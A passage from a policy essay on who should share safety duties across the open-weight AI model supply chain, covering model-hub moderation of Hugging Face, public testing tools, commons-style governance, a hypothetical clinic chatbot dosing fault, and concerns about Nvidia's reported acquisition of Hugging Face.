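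Models are harder to moderate than photographs or videos, because a moderator can look at a photograph but not at the millions of different images a model might produce. The hub also often cannot see what the developer trained the model on. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, or combine harmless facts into a damaging account of a living person. Gorwa and Veale add that it was unclear when hubs were legally liable for any of this. Nine of the 11 marketplaces they compared in 2023 had a content policy, but only two of those policies explicitly covered anything other than what models produce and how people use them.

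Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to report problems. Its *Moderation* explains that users can report a model for ethical, legal or technical reasons, which opens a public discussion. Public reports help other users, but they are a poor way to disclose a security flaw, because attackers can read them before anyone has prepared a fix. Having to report publicly could also deter a woman who wants the site to remove a sexual deepfake model of her. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company's content rules consider the consent of people whose identities appear on the site, so a private channel for such reports would fit its principles.

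Enforcement has been uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down one model that its publisher explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain the difference. Its policy forbids models designed to break into computers, but a model that never refuses requests is not necessarily designed for that.

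As its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains, GitHub sensibly handles such ambiguity by judging a project in context, including how its makers configure it, advertise it and support its users. A model hub could do the same. It might keep a researcher's model for studying refusals but would remove an identical file advertised to criminals.

Hugging Face also runs applications on its own computers, so it has more control than a host that only stores files. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the non-profit AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools there would undress a woman in a photograph on a plain request. Hugging Face could stop these tools from running. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation.

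Inference hosts also affect a model's performance, as well as its availability. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the same open model can differ in quality, speed and reliability between hosts, and that these differences change over time. A host should therefore tell customers which version it runs and whether that version is compressed, and warn them before changing either. Otherwise, a clinic might test one version of a model and use another with patients.

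Critics can fairly say that removing a model from one site often achieves little. *Monet* (2026) examined 8,318 harmful image models in an online archive and found that 12% were no longer on the site they came from. Two inference services together also offered 3,930 harmful image models, almost all on one service.

But many of these copies come from a small number of accounts. Hugging Face stored files for a quarter of the models in that archive, and just 424 accounts had uploaded them. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the 8,164 repackaged models in its study. Hubs could share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that others could recognise exact copies. This would not catch every version, because compressing a model changes its fingerprint, but it would make re-uploading thousands of identical files much harder.

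### Shared tools and public computing

Many small developers would take more care if it cost them less. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that volunteers and poorly funded organisations cannot reliably do the testing and monitoring that safe models need. Some of these researchers work for organisations that promote or build public and open AI, so they could benefit from the public funding they recommend.

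They want governments to pay for running, adapting and maintaining open models as well as training them, through institutions that answer to the public. Precedents include the BigScience project, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and a free program from EleutherAI that has become a standard way to test language models.

The most useful public service for a small fine-tuner might be a free one that runs a standard set of safety tests and reports the results. It could include tests in languages that commercial developers neglect. Small teams would still have to write tests for their own products, but they wouldn't each have to work out how to check for dangerous abilities or weakened refusals.

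In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes directing public money mainly to base developers. The US government would commit in advance to paying tens of billions of dollars in total to American developers whose open models met performance and safety criteria. Some public agencies would also favour secure American open models over closed ones. This could give everyone downstream a safer starting point, but most of the money would go to companies that can already train a leading model.

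Public programmes can also spread their money too thinly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that European grants helped many groups train models for particular languages, but left none with enough computing power for a leading model. This is less of a problem for safety tools, because thousands of developers can share a good set of tests, which costs far less than a leading model.

A more serious objection is that people may ignore free tools. The safer file format was free, yet 20 of the 24 derivatives in the earlier example did not use it. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that mentioned flagged models. The patterns showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from, and some developers had turned protections off.

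The best reply is to make the safe choice the default. Software that loads models could refuse unsafe file formats unless the user overrode it. The toolmaker would do the work once, and a three-person firm would benefit without reading any guidance.

Large developers could also do more of the work they now leave to volunteers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) suggests requiring anyone who publishes a sufficiently large open model to supply tested software for running it on at least one system other than Nvidia's CUDA, as well as tools for converting it to standard formats. Fewer people would then depend on conversions made by volunteers.

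### A voice in the rules and in running shared models

Six large companies and no small developers signed the White House accord in September 2026. Large companies tend to negotiate rules as if everyone had lawyers, auditors and a board committee. Small developers could point out impractical steps before they become standard.

Small developers rarely have time to help write standards, and thousands of them will not agree with one another. Trade groups that represent them may depend on larger companies for money. Standards bodies could partly address these problems by paying a rotating group of small developers for their time and asking a few two-person teams to try out each draft rule.

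Developers and users could also manage shared models themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations because their users made and enforced their own rules. Her findings contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's argument that people inevitably ruin shared resources such as pastures, because each person gains from taking more while everyone shares the damage. Ostrom identified eight principles that successful groups tend to follow.

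The table below applies them to a hypothetical group of clinics and developers that maintains a medical model.

| Ostrom's principle | What the group might do |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Decide which versions it maintains and who belongs |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask clinics for money or test questions in proportion to their use |
| Collective choice | Let members vote on changes to the rules |
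| Monitoring | Have members check the model's answers and publish the results |
| Graduated sanctions | Warn a member who breaks the rules, and expel one who continues |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Appoint a small panel of members |
| A recognised right to organise | Register as a cooperative |
| Several levels of organisation | Share warnings with similar groups elsewhere |

A published model is an unusual commons because the group can't exclude anyone from using it. A company could download the model, contribute nothing and ignore every rule, and it would still have its copy if the group expelled it.

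A model, unlike a pasture, can be copied without being used up, but the labour and computing power for testing, documenting and repairing it are limited. The group that maintains the model can control those resources. It could reserve technical support and free testing for members, and let only approved versions use its name. It should still publish safety warnings for everyone, because patients of a clinic that refuses to contribute deserve protection too. Some free-riding is therefore unavoidable, and a group that maintains an important model would probably need public money as well as members' contributions.

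### A fault in a clinic's chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a three-person firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a clinic's leaflets and sells the clinic a chatbot for patients. The firm keeps its version private and pays an inference host to run it. Eight months later, a researcher discovers that the base model sometimes gives a full day's dose of medicine as a single dose. If a patient should take the medicine in four parts, the chatbot could recommend four times the correct amount each time.

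The case is hypothetical, but situations like it are common enough. Nguyen and colleagues found 32 fine-tuned versions of one flagged medical model, although the flag concerned security rather than medical advice.

| | Present practice | With shared duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base developer | Corrects the model and updates its model card | Also publishes a warning that names the affected versions |
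| Model hub | Shows the new version to anyone who visits the page | Sends the warning to everyone who signed up for alerts about the model |
| Inference host | Does not know which base model the firm used | Checks the version the firm declared and forwards the warning |
| Three-person firm | May never hear of the fault | Blocks questions about doses, tells the clinic and repairs its model |
| Clinic | May learn of the fault only when a patient is harmed | Checks past conversations and contacts patients at risk |

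The firm and the clinic can stop the harm most easily, but under present practice they are among the least likely to know about it. The firm could block dosing questions within an afternoon, and the clinic could turn the chatbot off at once.

Shared duties would give the firm two chances to hear about the fault, from the hub and from the host. The hub's alert matters most if the firm runs the model on its own computers. The host's alert matters if the person who signed up with the hub has left the firm, which is a real possibility in a company of three.

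The permanent repair would take longer because the firm would have to fine-tune the corrected model on the same leaflets, then check that it handled doses properly and made no new mistakes. This might take days if the firm had kept its training data and a list of test questions, but with neither, the firm would almost have to start again.

Responsibility would also be easier to assign. The base developer should be responsible if it knew about the fault and failed to warn people. The firm should be responsible if it sold a medical chatbot without testing how it answered questions about doses, because it knew what the product was for. The clinic should be responsible if it let the chatbot give advice about doses without a nurse or doctor checking it. A safe harbour might protect the firm if reasonable tests would not have found the fault, but not if the firm was warned and did nothing.

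The arrangement would fail if the firm had started from a stranger's compressed copy with no base model listed, because neither alert would match the firm's records. The clinic could reduce this risk by refusing to buy a chatbot whose seller could not name the base model. Asking would cost the clinic nothing and might influence the firm more than a regulation it had never read.

### Where shared duties stop working

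Some developers are anonymous, which makes it hard to hold them to any duty. Hubs could require every publisher to prove their identity, but that would drive away volunteers with good reasons for privacy, including people living under repressive governments. It would be better for hubs to let anyone publish, clearly mark models from unknown developers, and ask for a verified contact only when a model becomes widely used. An application builder that chose an anonymous model would then take on more of the responsibility for testing it.

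Supply-chain duties can do little about copies that people keep and run privately, which is the main reason these duties cannot replace testing before release when a model might help someone cause a catastrophe. Courts can still punish people who misuse private copies, and banks, software companies and other possible targets can strengthen their defences.

Hosts in other countries may ignore a regulator's orders, but payment companies can sometimes exert more pressure. 404 Media reports that payment companies pushed Civitai to ban models of real people in 2025. But Civitai announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to copy the models elsewhere. Payment companies are also poor substitutes for regulators, because they decide in private and have little reason to protect lawful but unpopular projects.

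New duties would also give hubs more power over which developers succeed, because hubs would have to judge, label and remove models. This concern became more pressing in September 2026, when Nvidia said it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on and is the largest contributor of open models to the site, so it would enforce rules against its own competitors.

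Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every developer and not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since developers might leave a site that treated them unfairly. But HotHardware's *It's Official* recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI and turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the possibility that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products.

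If the law is going to depend on the hub, a promise is not enough. People who disagree with a Hugging Face moderation decision can complain to the company by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A hub with legal duties should have to give reasons for removing a model, apply the same deadlines to its owner's models as to everyone else's, and accept the decisions of an independent appeals body. It should also publish its safety warnings and records of models' origins in a form other hubs can use, so that developers keep them when they move.
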